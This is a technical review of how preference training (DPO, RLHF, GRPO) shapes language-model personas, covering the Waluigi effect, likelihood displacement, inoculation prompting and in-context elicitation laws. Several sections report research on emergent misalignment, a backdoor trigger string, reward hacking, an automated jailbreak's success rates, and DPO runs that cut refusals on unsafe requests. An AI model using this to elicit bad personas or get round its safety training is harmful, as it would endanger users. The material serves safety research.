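Lee, Kondor and Ngo give stability as one reason for a small ε. They study groups of personas that all benefit from being pooled, meaning that each assigns a higher average log-probability to the pool's outputs than to its own. They prove that this is impossible with only two outcomes or with an additive mixture, but possible with three or more outcomes under logarithmic pooling. A small enough change to the model preserves this property, but they don't say how small, and a developer's training run need not preserve it. The proof of Theorem 19 doesn't use the property, so the two-outcome example above is legitimate.

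The other reason is the KL penalty in preference training. For small changes, a limit of B on the KL divergence corresponds to an ε of about √(2B). In the worked case, the bound disappears at ε = 0.2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of only 0.02.

Preference training is meant to change the model, however, and the penalty discourages change without preventing it. In the earlier example where the optimum cut a bad answer from 10% to 0.2%, the change in log-probabilities has a size of about 1.24, six times the limit in the worked case. The theorem could still apply if the luigi's own push were larger than 1.24. But then another persona would have to cancel part of that push, and if that persona gives worse answers, the cancellation lowers the reward. The objective gives no reason to expect this. The change at a single token can be much smaller than the change over a whole answer, so a small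 ε is more plausible there, but the same objection about reward applies.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo ask readers to treat their analysis as a theoretical baseline "rather than as an immediate mechanistic identification claim about any particular model", and their paper contains no experiment on a language model. They describe words like "persona" and "Waluigi" as heuristic names for parts of a probability model.

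### Bringing out the bad persona in order to suppress it

The companion result, Theorem 21, is called "Waluigi shattering". It asks how far a small update can reduce the probability of a set of bad outcomes, A. Let g_A(o) be 1 − P(A) for outcomes in A and −P(A) for all others. Suppose developers can change the log-probabilities only by combining the existing personas' profiles, and that the change has a size of at most ε. To first order, the largest possible reduction in P(A) is

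$$\varepsilon\,\|\mathrm{Proj}_S\,g_A\|$$

where S is the set of all combinations of those profiles and the projection is the part of g_A that they can reproduce. Bringing out a new bad persona adds its profile to the set. If u is the part of the new profile that the old ones could not reproduce, the squared length of the projection grows by ⟨g_A, u⟩²/‖u‖².

For example, if the model behaves badly 10% of the time, g_A has a size of 0.3. Suppose the existing profiles reproduce a part of size 0.18 and the new one adds a part of size 0.24. The projection is then as long as g_A itself, because 0.18² + 0.24² = 0.3². With ε at 0.1, the best update reduces bad behaviour to 8.2% without the new persona and to 7% with it.

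The algebra is correct if, as the appendix requires, the new profile is not a combination of the old ones and its new part correlates with the bad outcomes. But the result isn't specific to villains, since any new profile that meets these conditions helps, including that of an unusually careful persona. Reinforcing the luigi does worse in the comparison because, under the theorem's assumptions, that strategy can't add a profile. The calculation also leaves out the harm of bringing out the bad persona, which changes the model too.

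There may also be nothing new to bring out. The work on persona vectors found a usable direction for evil very early in pretraining. If the bad persona's profile is already among the available ones, u is zero and the advantage disappears. Also, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the weights directly, so it isn't limited to combinations of existing personas.

### Toxic text in pretraining

The theorem's practical advice is still worth testing, and some experiments come fairly close to testing it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open language model, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%, and they trained each version twice. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic and scored the models' continuations of 3,000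 prompts from a hate-speech dataset, on a scale where 100 is the most toxic.

| Treatment | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering away from toxicity | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering away from toxicity | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model to begin with but less toxic after every treatment. DPO barely reduced the clean model's toxicity but removed almost half of the 4chan model's. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model's ability to predict ordinary text more than the clean model's. With weak steering, the difference was negligible.

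Li and colleagues explain the result by how the network stores concepts. A network has more concepts to represent than dimensions, so the directions for rare concepts overlap with those for unrelated ones. They measure this overlap, or entanglement, as the largest absolute cosine similarity between a concept's direction and any other. In a toy network with four dimensions and twelve features, rare features became less entangled as the training data included more examples of them. In the full-sized models, simple classifiers detected toxicity from the activations slightly more accurately when the training text included 4chan. A developer can suppress toxicity with fewer side effects if its direction overlaps less with others.

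This resembles Theorem 21 in that a better direction gives more control. It also matches Tice and colleagues' suggestion that seeing more bad behaviour early makes that behaviour easier for later training to target. But Li and colleagues changed the pretraining text, whereas the theorem is about bringing out a persona in a finished model, and their explanation requires no competition between personas. The theorem also does not predict that the benefit would shrink when the 4chan share rose too far. After DPO, toxicity was lowest at a 15% share and higher at 20%.

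Li and colleagues only steered their models away from toxicity. If West and Aydin are right, a cleaner direction for toxicity should also make it easier to steer a model toward toxicity, and someone worried about misuse would need that measurement. Li and colleagues did test an automated attack on 200 harmful requests. Without steering, it succeeded 82% of the time on the model trained with 10% 4chan text and 80% of the time on the clean one. With strong steering away from toxicity, the rates were 38.5% and 46%, respectively. These results don't suggest that the toxic text made the model much easier to attack, although with 200 requests, chance could account for either gap.

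### Supplying the trait during training

Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors, also proposed preventative steering, which adds the vector for an unwanted trait to a model's activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why this should improve the model rather than worsen it. With the vector already added, the model doesn't need to move in that direction to fit the data.

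Suppose the fine-tuning examples call for a hostility of 5 on some scale and the model starts at 0. Ordinary training has to raise the model's hostility to 5. If the vector supplies 4 during training, the weights only need to learn the remaining 1, and the model's hostility is 1 once the vector is removed. This explanation doesn't involve an opposite persona, and the procedure has no separate step to suppress the trait.

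Inoculation prompting does the same thing with a prompt. Two groups described it in 2025, in papers that share a title. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When each training example came with a system prompt telling the model to speak Spanish, the fine-tuned model almost never used Spanish without that prompt, but it still often wrote in capitals, which the prompt had not mentioned.

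The team then used three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, answers that cheat on tests, and unpopular tastes in art and music. A single system prompt that described the assistant as malicious greatly reduced the broader misalignment from all three, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data. In the insecure code tests, irrelevant prompts did not reduce the misalignment, and neither did a prompt worded much like an effective one that didn't mention the flawed code. Tan and colleagues infer that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general.

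In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on cheating in code, sycophancy, toxic replies, and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. With a suitable prompt, it reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four settings without much loss of the intended skill. They also found that prompts that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training tended to work better as inoculations, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in the four comparisons where they could calculate one.

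That correlation seems to support bringing out the bad persona first, but a prompt can work without visibly bringing out the behaviour beforehand. In the coding experiment with Qwen 2, a base model, none of the prompts produced any cheating before training, yet they still reduced it afterwards. The method is also sensitive to wording. In the sycophancy experiment, replacing a single word made one prompt much less effective.

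A more basic difference is that the developer in Theorem 21 brings out a bad persona and then pushes against it, while inoculation prevents a model from picking up a bad trait from flawed data and has no step that pushes against the trait. Both papers also used only supervised fine-tuning, although Tan and colleagues cite work by Azarbal and colleagues that found a similar method useful against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

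Inoculation can also affect how easily prompts elicit a trait later. Tan and colleagues trained a model to become misaligned only when a particular string appeared in the user's message. An inoculation prompt that mentioned an unusual string, without saying which one, made the trigger much less effective. But other prompts could still elicit traits that inoculation had made rare. In models inoculated against the effects of insecure code, even a short system prompt about the kind of code the model writes could produce broad misalignment. Tan and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to express the trait only in certain contexts. That would explain how a trait can be rare by default but still easy to elicit, without assuming that a good persona strengthened its opponent.

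## Probability that preference optimisation moves by accident

The theories so far explain bad behaviour after preference training by a character that the training has made stronger or easier to reach. Optimisation error can also raise the probability of a bad answer. The exact optimum never makes a low-scoring answer more likely on a prompt that the training covered, but real training only approximates that optimum, and DPO learns from two answers at a time without directly constraining the others.

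### A loss about two answers

Write Δ(y) for log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), the amount by which training has raised or lowered an answer's log-probability. The DPO loss given earlier then becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\lambda\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

The loss depends only on how much the preferred answer's probability has risen relative to the rejected one's. If both answers become ten times less likely, the loss stays the same. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that training can satisfy the objective by driving the rejected answer's probability towards zero, whatever happens to the preferred answer.

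Suppose a prompt contains a hostile statement and asks whether the model agrees. In the training data, "No" ranks above "Never", perhaps because raters found "Never" too abrupt. "Yes" doesn't appear in the data. The invented outcomes below all have the same loss.

| Answer | Before training | Displaced outcome | "Yes" unchanged | Exact optimum if "Yes" scores as low as "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
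| No (preferred) | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Yes | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

In each outcome, "No" is six times as likely as "Never", and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.15 when λ is 1. But in the displaced outcome, the model now usually agrees with the hostile statement.

The displaced outcome is also an exact optimum for a perverse reward. DPO's implied reward for an answer is λΔ(y) plus a constant. "Yes" has become 6.5 times as likely while "No" has lost a third of its probability, so "Yes" has the highest implied reward of the three answers, and no comparison in the data contradicts that. Comparisons that included "Yes" would help. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a DPO step raises an answer's probability when its true chance of winning a comparison exceeds the chance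 the current model implies. "Yes" would win far less often than its implied reward predicts, so training on those comparisons would lower its probability.

Training also keeps changing the model for a long time because its steps weaken slowly. The strength of each step is proportional to 1 − a, where a is the σ term in the loss and starts at 0.5. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) describes λ = 0.01 as a standard choice. At that value, a sixfold improvement in the ratio only raises a from 0.5 to 0.504.

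Pipano and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect the preferred answer to lose probability. They prove that the DPO loss can also be derived from an optimisation problem in which the KL penalty covers only the answers in the training data. At any optimum of that problem, both answers in a pair have at most 1/e, or about 37%, of their original probability, as long as some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward. This condition nearly always holds, because a prompt usually has two answers in the data and a vast number outside it. The result doesn't determine where the lost probability goes, so it could go to an even better answer.

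### Why similar pairs cause trouble

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability. It calls the displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

They produced both kinds with very little training. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. After a short round of SFT, they trained three small models with DPO on one prompt at a time and averaged the results over ten prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. In Gemma-2B, the same pair lowered "No" from 0.65 to 0.44, and "yes" and "Yeah" gained. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer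 "Yes" to "No" lowered "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the probability went to variants such as lower-case "yes".

The proposed explanation starts from the network's last step, which scores each token by multiplying the network's internal state by a vector for that token. Training on a pair moves the internal state along the difference between the two tokens' vectors. Among tokens outside the pair, those whose vectors point most strongly in that direction gain the most.

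Suppose the vectors have two dimensions, agreement and emphasis, with "No" at (−1, 0) and "Never" at (−2, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, −1), which points towards agreement because "No" is the milder refusal. The inner product with this difference is 1 for "Yes" at (1, 0) and −2 for "Nope" at (−1, 1), so training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" raises "Yes" relative to "Nope". The subtraction largely cancels the part that "No" and "Never" share, which is what made both of them refusals.

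For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. Let H₊ be the sum of the network's internal states as it processes the preferred answer, and H₋ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_+,H_-\rangle-\lVert H_+\rVert^2$$

If the two sums point the same way and have lengths of 10 and 12, the score is 120 − 100 = 20. If they are perpendicular, the score is 0 − 100 = −100. The derivation assumes the internal states can be adjusted freely, which is not true in a real network, but the score still predicted displacement well. On subsets of 512 pairs from a standard preference dataset, higher scores went with larger falls in the preferred answer's probability, and that probability rose on the lowest-scoring pairs. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict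 displacement.

### Training a model to refuse, and getting less refusal

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undo safety training. They took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, and sampled two answers from each model to each prompt in an unsafe set. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and a reward model broke ties. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most of the training pairs ranked one refusal above another.

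After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The models were trained only to refuse, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

The most effective remedy tested was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which raised the refusal rate above its starting point. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals fell again when more were kept. Adding an SFT term, which rewards the preferred answer directly, also prevented the fall but raised refusals less. Training on human-labelled answers from a varied set of other models caused no displacement.

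Unbalanced data can also cause a reversal, even when the pairs are distinct. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three answers worth 1, 2 and 0 points, and a model so simple that raising the first answer's probability necessarily lowers the second's. When 50 of the 60 comparisons were between the first and third answers, the second answer, which was the best, ended up with the lowest probability after DPO, 0.21. With ten comparisons for each pair, it had the highest, 0.48. A large network is far more flexible, but its answers still share parameters.

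Pipano and colleagues change the loss function rather than the training data. Their method, SquaredPO, replaces the KL divergence with a penalty that is smallest when an answer's probability hasn't changed. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts. Under DPO, 99.63% of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. After four passes, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the original model's 34.7% of the time, compared with 51% for SquaredPO. Displacement was milder with SquaredPO but still occurred, and the condition Pipano and colleagues derive is necessary but not sufficient to prevent it.

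### Pushing down an unlikely answer

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, identify another cause, the squeezing effect. When training pushes down an answer, the freed probability does not spread evenly over the alternatives. If training adjusts the answers' scores directly, a step of size η that pushes down y₋ changes every other answer by

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)\propto\pi(y)\,e^{\eta\,\pi(y)}$$

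An answer's boost grows with its probability, so the most likely answer gains probability and the less likely ones can lose it, even though training never pushed them down. The table shows the effect of one large step (η = 2) on four invented answers.

| Answer | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 87% | 48% |
| B | 20% | 9.2% | 37% |
| C | 9% | 3.3% | 13% |
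| D | 1% | 0.04% | 1.3% |

Pushing down D lowers its probability by less than one percentage point, but A's probability rises by 17 points, nearly all of it from B and C. Pushing down A instead raises the probability of every other answer.

This matters most for off-policy training, where the answers come from people or other models and are often unlikely under the model being trained. Ren and Sutherland tracked the probability of many kinds of answer during off-policy DPO on small Pythia and Qwen models. The preferred answers, the rejected answers and rephrasings of both became less likely. Meanwhile, the log-probability of the text formed by taking the model's most likely token at each step rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. This text is not necessarily good. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability explains why models sometimes repeat the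 same phrases after training.

Squeezing alone can't produce the "No", "Never" and "Yes" result. When both answers are single tokens after the same prompt, DPO pushes "No" up and "Never" down, and the side effects of the two pushes on other tokens cancel. Raising "Yes" then requires shared vectors, as in Razin and colleagues' theory. In longer answers, the two pushes act after different preceding words, so their side effects no longer cancel exactly.

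For personas, squeezing would usually help the developer. If the most likely answer is polite, pushing down an unlikely hostile answer makes the polite one even more likely. Squeezing becomes dangerous if the model's most likely answer is itself bad, because training that pushes down another answer then reinforces the bad one.

Ren and Sutherland propose running SFT on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely. With ChatGPT as the judge, the resulting model was preferred to the ordinary one 47% of the time before DPO and 69% after four passes of it. With Claude as the judge, the figures were 47% and 60%. The method resembles the advice to bring out a bad persona before suppressing it, but an ordinary property of gradients explains it without any persona. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a later paper on models that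 process images, also finds squeezing when the rejected answer is already easy to rule out. It attributes the effect to the unregulated push against that answer, not to preference optimisation in general.

### When the model samples its own answers

On-policy training uses answers sampled from the model itself, which should reduce squeezing because such answers are rarely very unlikely. But it doesn't prevent displacement. Razin and colleagues' refusal pairs were on-policy samples, and two refusals from the same model tend to be similar.

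But those pairs stayed fixed during training. In RLHF with PPO, the model keeps producing new answers, and the reward model scores them. If "Yes" rose to 65%, it would soon appear in most batches, receive a low reward and lose probability again. Sampling new answers therefore corrects the error that the fixed pairs left in place, as long as the reward model scores "Yes" correctly.

A milder version of the problem does occur with fresh samples. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, studied GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of answers to each question, then raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. They sampled eight answers to each mathematics question, made a single update, and measured how the probability of the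 correct answers changed. On some questions it barely rose, and on others it fell, most noticeably in a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. The affected questions tended to have answers that were marked wrong but were nearly right, or were right but in the wrong format.

Removing the downward pushes made the correct answers gain much more on these questions, but it lowered average performance by 1.3%. Deng and colleagues instead weakened the pushes only on the tokens that most harmed correct answers, which improved results in models of up to 3 billion parameters. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the squeezing analysis to GRPO and derives a score for spotting harmful tokens before each update. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) traces the same effect in models that use search tools to wrong answers that are unlikely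 and wrong answers that resemble correct ones, which are also the conditions behind squeezing and displacement in DPO.

So the mechanism is not specific to DPO, but the GRPO experiments tracked correct answers and do not show that opposite answers replaced them. They also used tasks with checkable answers. The evidence that preference training can accidentally make harmful answers more common comes mainly from DPO on fixed pairs.

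### A bad default is not a hidden persona

Displacement and the Waluigi effect would produce different test results. Displacement raises the rate of undesired behaviour even when no one steers the model, so a developer can find it by giving the trained model the same prompts again. In the Waluigi effect, the model behaves well until someone steers it.

Displacement can also lower the elicitation threshold, but only by moving the starting point. In the three-answer case, the log-odds of "Yes" rise from −2.2 to 0.6, so a user who wants "Yes" no longer has to steer. This change does not show whether the gain per sentence is any different.

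The distinction is harder to see if developers test on the wrong prompts. A test of ordinary questions would have missed the lost refusals, which occurred on unsafe requests. Red-teaming data could also obscure the distinction. If both answers in a red-teaming pair are refusals, displacement could make the model comply more when provoked but leave ordinary conversations unchanged, even though no opposite persona had grown stronger. Razin and colleagues' results make this plausible, but they measured compliance with harmful requests, not how readily a model takes on a character.

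### Less varied answers and deeper ruts

Preference training can also make a model's answers more alike, even when none of them is bad. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared SFT and RLHF versions of LLaMA 7B that summarised Reddit posts, sampling 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. RLHF made summaries of the same post much less varied in wording and meaning, but not in how often they contradicted one another. Summaries of different posts also became more alike, but by less. The researchers found no meaningful difference in diversity when they tested instruction following, possibly because their measures suit short texts.

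In practice, a larger KL penalty λ reduced variety further, even though it should keep the optimum closer to the SFT model and so preserve that model's variety. This is another sign that real training doesn't reach the optimum in the formula.

The preference stage may not cause all of the lost variety in a finished assistant's output. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the variety of next-token predictions and of whole answers in different ways. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards causes a similar loss, and Pipano and colleagues cite 2025 work that changes the divergence penalty to keep solutions varied.

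In the mixture model, a narrower default persona would raise β for any unusual character, whether a pirate or a villain. Narrowing could also matter for the attractor conjecture. In the comments on *the waluigi effect mega post*, Nardo suggested that RLHF had eliminated characters that alternate at random between good and bad behaviour, leaving only those that behave well until a specific phrase triggers them. If he is right, a character that has started behaving badly would be less likely to return to good behaviour.

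A toy calculation shows how narrowing would affect hostile spells in a conversation. Suppose a model in its friendly state turns hostile after 2% of its replies, and in its hostile state turns friendly after 10%. Hostile spells then last 10 replies on average and take up 17% of the conversation. Suppose training then sharpens every choice by squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to one. The chance of turning hostile falls to about 0.04% and the chance of turning friendly to 1.2%. Hostile spells now last about 82 replies on average but take up only 3% of the conversation. Sharpening makes both states harder to leave, but it has a larger effect on the friendly state because that state was already more stable. A user who had steered this model into hostility would find it harder to make it friendly again, even though it would be hostile less often overall. Kirk and colleagues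 studied single summaries, so we can't tell from their results whether RLHF lengthens hostile spells in real conversations.

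## The simpler account: training suppresses a behaviour without removing it

A simpler account is that tuning makes a bad behaviour rarer but leaves intact what the network learned in pretraining about how to produce it, so enough prompt text can bring it back. This explanation requires neither an opposite persona nor an accident of optimisation. If it is right, a tuned model may be easy to steer, but never easier to steer than its own base model.

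The exact optimum of preference training behaves like this if the reward gap between good and bad answers is the same for every prompt. In the earlier worked case, training lowers the log-odds of the bad answer by 4 for every prompt, so a graph of the log-odds against the amount of hostile text moves down without changing its slope. In the mixture model, α falls and β stays the same.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They fitted a formula to the way a behaviour returns as a prompt fills with examples of it, then checked which terms tuning had changed. They had reason to expect a shallow effect, because they cite about a dozen papers that found the results of later training superficial or easy to bypass, including *Safety alignment should be made more than just a few tokens deep* (Qi and colleagues, 2024).

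### The law and its terms

The formula treats in-context learning as Bayesian updating between tasks, where a task is anything that examples can demonstrate, including a persona. Suppose a prompt contains n examples of one behaviour. Write p for the probability of such an example under that behaviour, q for its probability under the model's other behaviours, and α for the prior weight of the demonstrated behaviour. The model then gives the next example a probability of

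$$\frac{\alpha\,p^{Kn+1}+(1-\alpha)\,q^{Kn+1}}{\alpha\,p^{Kn}+(1-\alpha)\,q^{Kn}}$$

This is an average of p and q, weighted by how likely each kind of behaviour is after n examples. The log-odds of the demonstrated behaviour are

$$\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}+nK\log\frac{p}{q}$$

so the gain per example is K log(p/q), which plays the part of β.

The efficiency K lets an example count for more or less than one full update. The derivation assumes all examples are identical and that the model updates once after each. Real models process an example token by token, and some examples are more informative than others.

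If p = 0.9, q = 0.1 and K = 0.5, the gain is 1.1 per example. If tuning lowers α from 10% to 0.2% and changes nothing else, the threshold rises from 2 examples to 5.6. With a long enough prompt, the tuned and untuned models both give the next bad example a probability of 0.9, because this probability cannot exceed p, which tuning hasn't changed.

As in the mixture model, the gain rises if tuning also makes the ordinary assistant more reliably polite. If q falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the gain is 3.4 and the threshold drops to 1.8 examples, slightly below the base model's. So the simpler account holds only if tuning leaves knowledge of the bad behaviour intact and doesn't reduce the probability of bad examples under the good behaviour so much that the higher gain outweighs the lower prior.

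The law fits real learning curves about as well as competing formulas. On the toy models described below, it was the best of four formulas at predicting a whole curve from its first 5%. On seven tuned Gemma and Llama models, most differences in fit between the formulas were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

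### Five artificial processes

To see what tuning does under controlled conditions, Arora and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on artificial text generated by five hidden Markov models. Each is a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step, with probabilities that depend on the state. The five processes were equally likely to produce a document, so the team knew what the prior should be. The networks used the GPT-2 design, with up to 16 layers and 114 million parameters. The team prompted them with short sequences from one process and measured the probability they gave to the correct final symbol of each sequence.

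Networks with fewer than three layers didn't learn from such examples. In deeper networks, the fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, as they should have been, and K tended to be higher when the examples were longer. This is some evidence that the fitted terms mean what their names suggest.

The team then ran SFT on text from one favoured process. Small amounts of SFT shifted the network's prior sharply towards that process but barely affected its knowledge of the other four. Larger amounts also reduced the probability of correct symbols for those four, so suppression can eventually remove knowledge. Larger networks needed more SFT before the prior shifted.

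In the DPO experiments, each training pair had a preferred sequence from the favoured process and a rejected one from another. Training lowered the probability of correct symbols for all five processes, including the favoured one, much like the likelihood displacement described earlier. The formulas also fitted worse as DPO continued, and the Bayesian law's error roughly doubled between the smallest and largest amounts of training. Arora and colleagues conclude that DPO affects more of a network's knowledge than SFT does. The toy experiments therefore support the simpler account better for SFT than for preference training.

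The preference pairs also limited what DPO could teach. Every prompt was just a start-of-document marker, so training penalised starting a sequence from a disfavoured process but never included a prompt where such a sequence was already under way. It would be unsurprising if the networks could still continue one. Real preference data contain more varied prompts, but the same problem arises when a steering prompt is unlike any of them.

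### What tuning changed in Llama 3.1

The most relevant experiment on real personas compares the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Arora and colleagues tested both on yes/no personality questions about Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy from Perez and colleagues' dataset, on harmful requests that a tuned model should refuse, and on two tests of ordinary ability. They filled the context window with examples and fitted the law to the resulting curves.

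Fine-tuning lowered the prior probability of unsafe behaviours, but with enough examples in the prompt, their probability still rose before levelling off. The paper concludes that alignment reduces the prior probability of harmful behaviour "but not its learnability under ICL" (in-context learning).

The fitted values in its appendix are harder to reconcile with that conclusion. The ranges for the personality traits cover both directions, such as psychopathic and non-psychopathic answers.

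| Test | K, base | K, tuned | p, base | p, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 0.033 | 1.539 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

If tuning had changed only the prior, K and p would be the same for both models. But on the personality questions, K fell by more than half after tuning, and p rose from about 0.6 to nearly 1. The base model's curve levels off only slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing between yes and no, whereas the tuned model eventually gives the demonstrated answer almost every time. The base model also performed worse in long prompts, which may have lowered its fitted p.

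The tuned model is easier to steer in the sense that it adopts the demonstrated persona more completely. But this is equally true of the harmless direction of each trait, which suggests that tuning made the model better at following examples in general. That explanation doesn't require the undesired persona to have a special status.

Harmful requests show the opposite pattern. K more than doubled, but p fell to 0.39, so the tuned model's fitted curve never reaches one half, no matter how many examples the prompt contains. These numbers need some caution because Arora and colleagues measured the probability of a standard opening phrase, not whether the answer was harmful, and the law's error for the tuned model was about ten times as large as on the personality questions.

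We can't tell from the table whether the gain per example changed, because the gain also depends on q, which the appendix doesn't list. We can make a rough estimate for the personality questions, since each has only two answers. If the Machiavellian and non-Machiavellian personas always favour opposite answers, q for one is about 1 minus p for the other. That makes q about 0.39 in the base model and at most 0.008 in the tuned model. The gain per example is then more than four times as large in the tuned model, at least 0.32 compared with about 0.07 in the base model. For the other two traits, the tuned model's gain is at least three times the base model's.

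I wouldn't put much weight on these estimates. A fit can offset a lower K with a lower q, and it is hard to tell a q of 0.008 from a q of 0.03. K can also be unstable. On the reasoning test, K rose by a factor of 46, but the base model scored at about chance, so there was hardly any learning to measure. Still, the estimates show that the published values are consistent with a large increase in the gain.

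Like the comparison of Llama 2 models, this one has no SFT-only version, so it can't isolate the effect of preference training.

### Does this contradict the fivefold rise in β?

The two studies measured different things, although their results sound incompatible. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times larger in the chat model than in the pretrained one, whereas Arora and colleagues report that tuning left learnability unchanged.

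| | Wolf and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 2 13B and its chat version | Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version |
| Unit of prompt text | A sentence written by a fine-tuned copy | A question or request with its answer |
| What they scored | The probability of eight-token continuations | The probability of the answer or its opening phrase |
| Source of the estimate | The slope of a KL curve | A formula fitted to a learning curve |
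| Reported difference | β about five times larger after tuning | A lower prior for unsafe behaviours after tuning |

The scoring matters because a one-word answer leaves almost no room for the differences in style that may inflate Wolf and colleagues' estimate. Their estimate also covers only the first eight tokens of a reply. If tuning mostly changes the first few tokens, as the title of Qi and colleagues' paper suggests, the estimate would overstate the change over a whole answer.

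A steeper KL curve also doesn't necessarily mean that a model is easier to steer. In the mixture model, a lower prior raises the start of the curve without changing its slope. But suppose any model needs about three sentences to adapt to the character of a prompt, however unusual. A divergence that starts at 24 would then fall by 8 per sentence, and one that starts at 4.5 would fall by 1.5. The first slope would be about five times steeper only because the divergence started higher. Tuning would have made the behaviour rarer without changing how much text it takes to bring it out.

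I therefore don't think the findings conflict. The fivefold figure may be partly a side effect of suppression and style, and the claim of unchanged learnability is stronger than the fitted values support. Neither comparison shows that tuning lowered the elicitation threshold. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the pretrained model gave bad answers after less text than the chat model did.

### When each example adds less than the last

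A further set of measurements separates the starting log-odds from the gain. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave tuned models up to 128 examples of a persona's yes/no answers while also pushing their activations along a steering vector for that persona. They used the same three traits as Arora and colleagues, plus moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The log-odds of an answer that matched the persona followed

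$$b+\gamma N^{c}+a\,m$$

where N is the number of examples and m is the strength of the push. The starting log-odds are b, while γ and c determine how fast the examples take effect, and a is the effect of the steering vector. (The paper writes 1 − α for c, but α here remains the prior weight.) Because c is below 1, each example adds less than the one before.

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. The formula predicted the number of examples needed to reach 50% almost as well. Results were similar for Qwen and Gemma models of similar size.

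Diminishing returns make suppression more effective than the mixture model implies. Without internal steering, the threshold is (−b/γ)^(1/c). If γ is 1.1 and c is 0.5, a behaviour with a default rate of 10% takes 4 examples to reach a rate of 50%, and one with a default rate of 0.2% takes 32. If every example added the same amount, the numbers would be 2 and 5.6. In both cases, suppression backfires only if γ rises by more than a factor of about 2.8, assuming c stays the same.

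In this formula, a steering vector shifts the starting point but doesn't change γ. If tuning acted like a permanent push away from the bad persona, as the simpler account suggests, a base model and its tuned version would differ only in b. Bigelow and colleagues didn't test any base models, so their results can't confirm this. Steering was also additive only when it was moderate. Very strong steering made the answers drift towards 50%, even after many examples.

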